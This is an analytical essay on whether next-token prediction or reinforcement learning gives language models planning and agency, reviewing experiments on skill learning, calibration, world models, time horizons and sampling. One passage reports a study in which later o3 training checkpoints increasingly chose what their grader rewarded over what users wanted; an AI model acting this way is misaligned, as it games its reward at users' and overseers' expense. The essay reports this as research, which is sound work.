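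"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" describes an experiment on an artificial dataset of 500 tasks. Each input names a task and gives 100 bits, and the network must determine whether an odd number of three particular bits are 1. Which three bits matter depends on the task, and some tasks occur much more often than others. The networks learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency, starting with the most common. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, but the average loss over all tasks declined smoothly.

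The evidence from real language is weaker. Loss on a few tokens dropped suddenly at a particular model size, but loss on most tokens fell at several sizes, as if several skills contributed. Michaud and colleagues also tried to identify the skills of a very small model by grouping tokens that would change the network in similar ways. Group sizes declined with an exponent of about −1.24, while the theory predicts −1.08, and the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete units.

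*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that a skill's learning time is inversely proportional to its frequency only under the simplest training method. In its alternative, the Domino model, skills are learned one after another at a steady rate. This makes little difference for the frequencies above. The thousandth skill would take 1,000 times as long to appear as the first, instead of about 1,800 times. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites research in which breaking down a language model's loss by type of example revealed breakthroughs that the average had hidden. It also cites a study that examined models at successive stages of training and found that they learned the parts of a task before the whole.

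That second finding matters for planning, which combines many simpler abilities. In the original model, every skill takes up the same amount of capacity, so only a skill's frequency determines when a network learns it. Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-star puzzle shows that frequency isn't enough, because the models never learned to make a short plan even though every training example called for one.

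### One skill for many rare cases

The calculation changes if one ability helps with many subjects. Suppose chess commentary, legal strategy, detective plots and 997 other subjects each supply one token in ten million that requires thinking ahead. A separate skill for each subject would save 0.0000005 nats, and training might never produce it. A single procedure that worked for all 1,000 would save 0.0005 nats and use less of the model's capacity than 1,000 separate skills. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that they treat skills as independent, and that a network of interdependent skills might be more realistic. In such a network, a basic ability could be worth learning because other skills depend on it.

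This is the best case for expecting deliberation from training that stops early, but shortcuts weaken it. A model can learn common chess openings and stock detective plots long before it can think ahead, and these shortcuts remove some of the loss that thinking ahead would have removed. Suppose shortcuts already save 4 of the 5 nats on nine out of ten deliberation tokens. A general procedure would then save 1 nat on those tokens and 5 on the rest, or 1.4 on average, so it would lower the overall loss by only 0.00014 nats instead of 0.0005. It would help most in unfamiliar situations, where the model has no shortcut. A general agent has to handle these situations, but they occur least often in training.

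### Calibration as an easy gain

A model's confidence is much easier to improve, because a simple correction that requires no understanding of the text can help with many tokens. Suppose a model gives a probability of 70% to tokens that come next only 60% of the time. Lowering those forecasts to 60% reduces the loss by an average of about 0.023 nats per forecast. If the model makes this mistake on one token in 45, the correction reduces the overall loss as much as learning to deliberate does in the example above.

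*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) considers adjustments that depend only on the forecast, such as replacing every 70% with 60%. It proves that a forecaster is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would lower its expected loss. Like Kalai and colleagues' result about rescaling a model's probabilities, this holds even if the loss is far above the minimum.

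A network can't make every conceivable adjustment, so the main theorem considers only gradual ones, which treat similar forecasts similarly. For yes-or-no outcomes and squared error,

(calibration error)² ≤ the largest fall in loss that a gradual adjustment can achieve.

If no gradual adjustment to a model's predictions can lower the loss by more than 0.0001, the calibration error is at most 0.01. Błasiok and colleagues prove a similar result for the loss that language models minimise. They suggest that modern networks are calibrated because a few extra layers could make such an adjustment, so training is unlikely to end while one would still lower the loss. This last step is a plausible conjecture and not part of the proof.

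Minimising the loss doesn't always produce calibration. In one example, two equally large groups are spread evenly along a line, one between −3 and 1 and the other between −1 and 3. Anyone between −1 and 1 is equally likely to belong to either group. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, fits a smooth S-shaped curve, which rises between −1 and 1 even though the true probability there is a constant 50%. Even the curve with the lowest loss is therefore miscalibrated. Forecasting 50% for everyone would be calibrated but would have a higher loss.

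These adjustments use only the information from the context that the forecast already reflects, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that a model they can no longer improve can find a proof or a winning move. Experiments with whole answers support this. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* measures confidence by sampling 50 answers to a question, counting "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer, and recording how often the most common one appears. In tests of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and the less accurate ones were no worse calibrated than the others.

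Training produced reliable calibration in the cases that call for the least deliberation, but calibration broke down when base models worked through mathematics problems in writing. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but the models gave it much less than 100% of the time, so they were underconfident. This fits the condition mentioned earlier, since a model can predict the distribution of its answers when asked for the capital of France, but not when given a problem it has yet to work through.

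### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Calibration and low loss don't show whether a model's predictions come from shortcuts or from a grasp of the subject. Researchers can tell the difference more easily in small worlds whose rules they know. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model has recovered the rules of such a world if it identifies the legal next moves exactly in every situation. A model that does so in nearly every situation may still have recovered very little of the rules. For example, suppose two players drop discs into a Connect Four board with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. A program that ignores the board and gives each column a probability of 1/7 proposes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

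For a more realistic test, they trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route listed a starting point, a destination, and then directions such as "N" or "SW". Some models learned from shortest routes and others from random walks. Nearly 100% of the turns the models rated most likely were legal. When asked for new routes, the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time.

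The researchers then tested whether the models treated two different routes to the same intersection alike. Two taxis at the same corner with the same destination should have the same possible continuations, however they got there. The model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1 on this test, and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. When the researchers drew the map that best fitted the random-walk model's directions, it contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others.

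The weakness appeared when the shortest-route model had to take detours. Replacing 1% of its turns with other legal ones reduced its share of valid routes from 99% to about two-thirds, and replacing 10% reduced it to less than one in ten. The random-walk model was much less affected, and 74% of its routes were still valid when random turns replaced three-quarters of its own. An agent needs to be able to recover in this way because its plans often go wrong.

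Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, later studied the random-walk model's internal activity and reached a different conclusion about its map. From this activity, they could read off which intersection the taxi had reached, with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also edited the activity to place the taxi at a different intersection next to its destination. In 200 test cases, the model then chose the right move for the new intersection 93% of the time, and never did so without the edit.

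According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model represents the street map well but sometimes loses track of the taxi's location. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. When the signal for the current intersection weakens, the pattern for another can take over, and the model then proposes a turn that doesn't exist at the taxi's actual location. The signal weakens most when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination. Such positions made up only 0.1% of positions in ordinary routes, so mistakes there added little to the training loss, but they made up 5.4% of positions in the test. Strengthening the correct signal after every move raised the share of fully legal rides from 91.5% to 97.3%.

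This partly answers the criticism of the random-walk model, but not of the models trained on purposeful routes. In the model trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could read the position reliably for only 12.7% of intersections. That model had learned to track the direction of the destination, but represented the streets poorly. Human writing resembles that model's training data in one respect, because writers usually know what they are working towards and leave out their false starts.

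The random-walk model also had a compass. Removing it left the moves legal but made distant destinations very hard to reach, so the model's knowledge of the map was separate from its ability to head for a goal. Beckmann and colleagues also found that a single adjustment to the model's internal activity could switch it between wandering, as in its training data, and driving almost straight to its destination. In this small world, at least, a network that had learned to predict wandering already had what it needed to travel purposefully.

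### Orbits without gravity

The planetary experiment by Mullainathan and his colleagues, described earlier, shows how little a model may have to understand to predict well. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. The researchers then trained the model further to predict the force on each planet. For each of five sets of solar systems, a program searched for a formula to fit the model's answers, and the resulting laws conflicted. In one, the force depended on the sine of the distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a comparison model that was given the planets' true masses, positions and velocities.

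However, predicting these orbits didn't require Newton's law. Kepler had described planetary orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them, and the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so a predictor could just continue each ellipse. The result therefore shows that the knowledge a predictor needs for one task may not carry over to a closely related one, but not that a model can predict well without the knowledge its task requires.

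*From Kepler to Newton*, a reply by Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), traces the failure to the model's design. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token. The model started with no information that token 3,000 was next to token 3,001, and it never learned this well. Liu and colleagues instead gave the model the coordinates as numbers, and added noise to the positions it learned from so that small errors would not build up. It then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it no longer had enough of the orbit to fit a curve, and it began to represent forces, as Newton did. Which method the model learned depended on how much of the past it could see, although the task in both cases was to predict the next position.

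Vafa and colleagues suggest that models tend to group situations by which tokens can legally come next. They fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board in the game Othello from the moves so far. The reconstructed board often had some squares wrong, but it frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. Beckmann and colleagues saw similar grouping in the taxi model early in training, before it could reliably tell intersections apart. They regard this grouping as useful because a model that confuses two intersections with the same exits still proposes a legal turn.

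Developers can try to correct this by changing the objective. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) compare current transformers to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the sky accurately but implied that the Moon's distance from Earth varied by a factor of two. A transformer can look up any earlier token, so next-token prediction doesn't push it to keep a compact summary of the situation. The researchers add a second objective, which trains the model to predict its own next internal state. They prove that a model that meets both objectives perfectly has a summary of everything in the past that helps predict the future.

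Beckmann and colleagues compared a small taxi model trained this way with an ordinary one of the same size. They could recover the correct next intersection from the first model's internal activity in 94.8% of cases, compared with 81.9% for the ordinary model. But the first model completed only slightly more of the detour tests, 78.5% compared with 77.5%.

### Better than people at guessing the next word

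By 2022, language models were better than people at next-token prediction. Shlegeris and colleagues asked 60 people to guess each token of web pages before seeing it. The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3 on the same kind of text. Even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and did no better than the rest.

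Models learn to assign probabilities to tokens rather than only guess the most likely one, so a second experiment asked people to judge how likely one token was compared with another. Shlegeris and colleagues estimated from the answers that people would have a higher loss than the smallest version of GPT-2. Both experiments put people at some disadvantage. Participants weren't used to dividing text into tokens, and the gap in the first experiment narrowed considerably for tokens that were whole words. In the second, participants could choose from only eleven probabilities and may have been poor at judging them.

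Even so, the models that beat humans at next-token prediction were far from being capable agents. Shlegeris and colleagues note that people considered the language models of the time worse than humans at answering questions and writing code, and that GPT-2 wrote less coherently than a person. They explain that a writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to assign probabilities to all the plausible ones, so it uses capacity on details that don't affect coherence.

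This counts against treating human-level prediction as a sign that a model must have learned to deliberate. Bachmann and Nagarajan make the same point about planning, and add that models may predict better than people because they store more general knowledge. Suppose a news story mentions the deputy mayor of a small town. A model that recalls the surname from earlier reports may reduce its loss by as many nats as it would by solving a chess problem. A reader who has never heard of the deputy mayor would predict the surname less well, but could still plan a journey to the town.

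## What reinforcement learning added to models trained on prediction

The agents of 2025 and 2026 can write and debug software for hours without help, far beyond anything the base models of 2022 could do. But developers trained these agents with reinforcement learning as well as next-token prediction. Prediction may already give a model the abilities of an agent, with reinforcement learning only bringing them out, which would support step 3 of the argument. Or prediction may supply knowledge and a command of language, and reinforcement learning then develops the ability to act as an agent. In that case, even a near-perfect predictor might lack the agency that step 3 attributes to it.

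### A forecast that broad agents would not arrive

In March 2025, the AI safety writer Thane Ruthenis predicted in *A Bear Case* that no known way of improving language models, including reinforcement learning, would produce broad agents. Ruthenis thought that models mostly apply templates memorised from their training data, which would explain why a model can do one task and fail at a very similar one, even though anyone who could do the first could also do the second. If so, reinforcement learning would make models reliable in fixed settings, but that reliability would not carry over to subjects where answers are hard to check.

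Ruthenis also thought that models lose direction over long tasks. An agent adding a payment method to an online shop can begin with a familiar template. After 200 edits, the shop's code may resemble nothing in the training data, and the agent has to keep working toward its goal without a template. He thought that learning more templates would only postpone the failure. He observed that software agents broke down once a program became complex enough, and that game-playing agents got stuck in loops.

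He didn't expect longer written reasoning to solve mathematics, but he wrote that if it did, the rest of his predictions might no longer hold.

In software, the evidence has gone against the claim about long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure by timing human experts on a collection of mostly software tasks. The best models then had a horizon of about an hour. A year later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,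 Shetty et al., 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on new, harder tasks.

Cole Wyeth, who had also been sceptical, lost a bet about how fast these task lengths would grow. He wrote that he had underestimated how far models that reason in writing could improve. He had also doubted that techniques for predicting text would work for reinforcement learning. When he first revised his view, he still found agents of little use outside programming and thought they were weakest at long series of decisions, such as in a Pokémon game.

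In 2026, AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP and L = BPL and refuted the exponential-time hypothesis. These results are relevant to the exception, although Ruthenis didn't define what solving mathematics would mean. Memorised templates are a poor explanation for proofs that experts had sought for decades.

His claim about breadth has held up better. METR's November tests included work that calls for judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did find progress on tasks that are hard to score, so the weakness may be temporary.

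Benchmarks may also overstate what the models can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) looks at models' time horizons, meaning the length of task they complete 80% of the time, and compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from inside two AI companies. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observes in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

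The measure is also uncertain. According to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, although the doubling time hardly changes under different analyses. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. But even if the 27-hour horizon should really be 12 hours, that is a long time for an agent to stay on course if it is only following templates.

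### When progress sped up

The timing of this progress suggests that reinforcement learning caused a good part of it. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimates that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounted for a sizeable share of computing spending. Kinniment and colleagues report a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November.

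Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures, which mostly concern programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. It found no acceleration on a fourth measure, a machine-learning benchmark that gives models no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that setting. However, the benchmark had only about a year of earlier data, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration.

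More reinforcement learning did not bring sudden leaps, however. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reported no very large jumps despite much larger training runs, though it put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024. Faster progress fits both readings, since rewards could speed it up by creating abilities or by making better use of existing ones.

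### Giving a base model many attempts

One way to look for hidden ability is to let a model try the same problem many times. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to compare open models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. The reward-trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. At 128 attempts, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its reward-trained version by about 9 percentage points on Minerva, a mathematics benchmark.

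Training can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt while lowering the share of problems it solves in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%, for an average of 6%. Training raises A to 90% but reduces B to zero, so the average rises to 45%. Given 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model can solve only A. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern during training, when success on the training problems at one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

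Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind its correct answers to the hardest problems. In a set of school mathematics problems, the base model gave at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest questions it answered correctly. It also assigned high probability to the solutions that the model trained with reinforcement learning wrote. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes correct reasoning more frequent without introducing new kinds of reasoning.

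They found that distillation, in which a model learns to predict reasoning written by a stronger model, did extend the range of problems a model could solve. Distillation is next-token prediction on text that spells out the steps human authors tend to omit. So in these experiments, training on prediction added ability that training on rewards did not. But the stronger model had itself been trained with reinforcement learning.

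The results cover fairly small models and problems with a single answer. In programming and in problems with pictures, the comparison models had already learned to follow instructions, so they weren't pure base models. A language model also gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any proof. A program that typed at random would too, so an ability counts as latent only if a feasible number of attempts can reveal it.

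### Searching for an answer the model already rates highly

After a model generates hundreds of answers, someone still has to pick out the right one. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get a good answer from a base model without further training, a checker or a reward. Their method favours complete answers to which the model assigns a high probability. It samples each answer x in proportion to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the model's probability for the whole answer and α is set to 4.

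This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the model's probabilities one token at a time. For example, suppose a model is choosing between two opening steps for a proof. Step A has a probability of 40% and only one continuation. Step B has 60%, divided equally among three continuations, so each complete proof that begins with B has 20%. With α = 2, sharpening one token at a time gives A a weight of 0.4² and B a weight of 0.6², so the model chooses B 69% of the time. Sharpening whole proofs gives B a weight of 3 × 0.2² instead, because each of its three proofs is squared separately, and the model chooses A 57% of the time.

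No one can calculate p(x)^α for every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the result. Their program writes a block of tokens, picks a random point in the text so far and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps or rejects the new version at random, with odds that favour the version to which the model assigns a higher probability. After ten attempts, it moves on to the next block.

The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved with a single final answer. The reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems.

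| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Karan and Du's sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

In mathematics, lowering the temperature alone gave two-thirds of the improvement that reinforcement learning did, and Karan and Du's method gave 87% of it. The method did slightly better than reinforcement learning in programming, which the training hadn't covered, but it used about nine times as many tokens per answer.

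These results strongly support the view that rewards bring out existing ability, but they don't show that prediction on ordinary text produced that ability. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), which tests later versions of the method, describes Qwen2.5-Math-7B as a base model specialised in mathematics. The search program also contributes to the results. Habryka's worry about one-token reasoners was that pretraining doesn't teach a model to choose a token based on what will follow it. Here a separate program does some of that choosing, using the model's probabilities.

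### The coverage principle

There is a mathematical reason why prediction should prepare a model for this kind of selection. Reinforcement learning can reward a good answer only if the model sometimes produces one. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask how often a model makes good answers so rare that nobody would find them. For a prompt x and an answer y drawn from the training data, they define

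Cov_N = P[ π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N ],

where π is the true probability of the answer and π̂ the model's. Cov_N is the share of answers that the model makes at least N times too rare, so lower is better. If a certain proof has a true probability of 1 in 100 and the model gives it 1 in 500, the proof is five times too rare. It counts against the model at N = 5 but not at N = 10, and a thousand attempts would still have an 86% chance of producing it.

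Prediction loss gives only a weak guarantee about coverage. If D is the model's total excess loss over a whole answer, in nats, then

Cov_N ≤ D / (ln N − 1).

With the excess of 0.25 nats per token discussed earlier, D is 250 for an answer of 1,000 tokens. The formula then guarantees nothing unless N is above 10¹⁰⁹, far more attempts than anyone could make.

Coverage can still be good because one unforeseen answer, which can make the average loss enormous, adds no more to Cov_N than its share of the data. If one document in a thousand contains a word to which a model gave zero probability, the loss is infinite, but Cov_N rises by only 0.001. Chen and colleagues prove in their main theorem that a model fitted by next-token prediction can therefore reach good coverage with much less data than it needs for a low total loss, and that this guarantee doesn't automatically weaken as answers get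 longer. In their experiments on graph puzzles, total excess loss grew with answer length, but coverage at the end of training did not get worse.

This changes the role of step 4. If developers intend to use reinforcement learning, a model only has to produce good answers often enough for that training to reinforce them, which doesn't require coming near the entropy floor. Better prediction also doesn't guarantee a better starting point, because in some of the experiments coverage got worse while the loss was still falling.

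The theorem assumes that the training data contain good answers with a probability that isn't tiny, and that some model of the chosen type could match the data exactly. The first assumption is reasonable for textbook-style exercises, but there may be no data showing a good course of action for a general agent in an unfamiliar setting.

### What longer training on rewards can add

Yue and colleagues left open whether longer reinforcement learning could take a model beyond what its base model can do. *ProRL*, a paper from the chip company NVIDIA also published in 2025, reported that it could. The team used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model could solve some tasks that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it made. The gains were largest where the original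 model had been weakest. However, the original model had already learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a reward-trained model, so the experiment didn't start from pure prediction.

The order of the problems may matter as well. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for the same side using a curriculum, which presents training problems in a planned order, typically from easy to hard. The expected number of successes shows why this could help. In a common set-up, a model makes eight attempts at each problem. If each attempt at a hard problem has a one-in-a-million chance of success, 10,000 such problems will produce 0.08 successes on average, so training will usually have nothing to reinforce. If training on easier problems first raises that chance to one in a thousand, the same 10,000 problems will produce about 80 successes.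 A model can therefore gain in stages an ability that no feasible number of attempts would have revealed at the start.

On long tasks, it is harder to tell whether reinforcement learning drew out an existing ability or created a new one. A model that takes the right step 95% of the time and can't undo mistakes completes a 20-step task in 36% of attempts, but a 1,000-step task only about once in 10²² attempts. If rewards raise its reliability to 99.9% per step, it completes the 1,000-step task in 37% of attempts. The original model could already take each step, so in one sense the ability was latent. But nobody could have completed the long task by sampling from that model, and many real actions, such as sending an email, don't allow a second attempt.

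A general agent has to succeed over long stretches, so the extra reliability from reinforcement learning is a real addition. Prediction alone wouldn't supply it, because a perfect predictor copies people's mistakes. Reinforcement learning removes them by selecting for results, as when a model is retrained on its own games.

### Better at acting, worse at predicting

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared base models such as Llama 2 with versions that developers had adapted for conversation using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward reflects people's preferences among answers. The adapted versions were better agents but worse at predicting encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and news. They were worse even at predicting conversations, the kind of text they were meant to produce. If agency came from ever better prediction, we might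 expect the better agents to be the better predictors.

The adapted models might still have ranked likely words well, even if their probabilities were distorted. To check this, Li and colleagues had models rank candidates for the last word of a story passage. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 ranked the right word first 68.4% of the time before adaptation and 56.7% afterwards. The 70-billion-parameter version dropped only from 67.6% to 66.5%, but the average number of wrong words it ranked above the right one rose from 6.2 to 8.6.

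Further training on prediction did not remove the difference either. The researchers trained both kinds of model on text from the same collections as the tests, and the adapted models still did worse. They call this evidence that the lost ability isn't trivial to recover, but leave open whether the knowledge remains in the network.

Li and colleagues think acting and predicting require different probabilities. To carry out a long plan, an agent has to know roughly what it will do later, so it benefits from making its own actions predictable. When an adapted model continued its own text, it gave its most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well under 0.7 for base models. Its answers also followed a common outline. Among 100 answers to the same question, the most frequent ten-token phrase appeared in about 60.

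The conflict can be calculated for a single choice. If half of all authors give a story a happy ending and half a sad one, a perfect predictor gives each ending 50% and has a loss of 0.69 nats. A writer who plans a happy ending and carries it out 95% of the time gives the happy ending 95% and the sad one 5%. Those probabilities have a loss of 1.52 nats on other people's stories, but only 0.20 nats on the writer's own.

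This shows that one set of output probabilities can't serve both aims, but a single network still might. It could learn to predict when the context calls for prediction and to act when it calls for action, just as a chess master can name the move a beginner would play and then play a better one. Li and colleagues reply that a network of fixed size must still divide its capacity between the two. First-choice accuracy dropped much less for the larger Llama, which suggests that this division may do less harm as models grow, though two models are weak evidence for a trend.

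Later work supports the narrowing more than the permanent loss. Karan and Du found that reward-trained models' mathematical answers cluster among the base model's most probable answers, and that extra attempts help these models less than they help the base model. That experiment didn't measure how well the models predict ordinary text. Li and colleagues studied models from before the large increase in reinforcement learning. Developers had also trained some of those models on sample conversations, so rewards may not explain the whole loss.

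Whatever the cause, lowering a model's prediction loss towards the entropy floor changes its outputs in different ways from making it a better agent. A model can become a better agent while becoming a worse predictor, so the agents of 2026 are poor evidence that perfect prediction would produce similar agents.

### Where a goal comes from

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, raised a more basic objection in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that next-token prediction doesn't give a model a real goal, because predicting text doesn't change the world the text comes from. Without a goal, he said, nothing defines which actions are right, so a model trained this way has no proper basis for learning from experience later.

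The first half fits the earlier point that pretraining never rewards a model for influencing the text. Patel replied to the second half, suggesting that imitating people gives a model a reasonable first approach to a problem, which reinforcement learning can then improve using real results. The coverage principle makes this reply more precise. Prediction has to make good answers common enough that the model produces some during reinforcement learning and is rewarded for them, but it doesn't have to contain the goal.

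Rewards might supply the persistent aim that prediction doesn't require. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another. A grader might, for example, reward short answers when users want full explanations. Versions from later in the run more often did what they had been taught the grader would reward.

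Because the tendency grew during the run, pretraining can't be the whole explanation. But the rewards need not have created a goal from nothing. Human writing includes the work of many students who write what the examiner wants to read, and a base model has to predict it. Reinforcement learning might make the model simulate such a student more often, or it might give the network an aim that persists whichever character it is writing. In Christiano's terms, the model would still be thinking via predicting a person in the first case, but not necessarily in the second. The experiment can't distinguish the two cases, because it measured which side the models took, and that would be the same in both.

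### A test that starts from pure base models

Failing to find an agent by prompting a base model doesn't prove that the model can't act as one. Ruthenis argued that telling models to think step by step improved their reasoning almost at once, while nobody had found a similar prompt that made them pursue goals. A commenter replied that prompts hadn't produced very long, self-correcting reasoning either. Reinforcement learning did produce it, and about 1,000 written examples were then enough to bring it out in other models.

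Many current base models are also unsuitable for testing what prediction alone can produce. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a base model whose training includes a reasoning stage, and notes that several recent base models can solve difficult tasks without being shown examples, though sometimes only in a small share of attempts. If their training text includes reasoning written by reward-trained models, some of the ability that seems to come from prediction came indirectly from rewards.

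A better experiment would train a series of base models, from weak to strong predictors, only on text that people wrote before language models were common. Researchers would invent interactive tasks with unfamiliar rules, each hundreds of steps long and easy for a program to score, and reserve half of them for testing. One copy of each model would learn, without rewards, to predict 1,000 written examples of people working through the other half. A second copy would train on those same tasks with long reinforcement learning. Both copies would then attempt each test task once, and then many thousands of times.

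If prediction had already produced general agency, the 1,000 examples should bring out most of it, so the first copy would do nearly as well as the second, and its results would improve as the base model's prediction loss fell. If rewards create the ability, the first copy would keep failing even with thousands of attempts, while the second would improve with more reinforcement learning. Some of the tasks should also come with a story in which the most natural next step lowers the score. A model would take that step only if it were continuing the story rather than pursuing the score.
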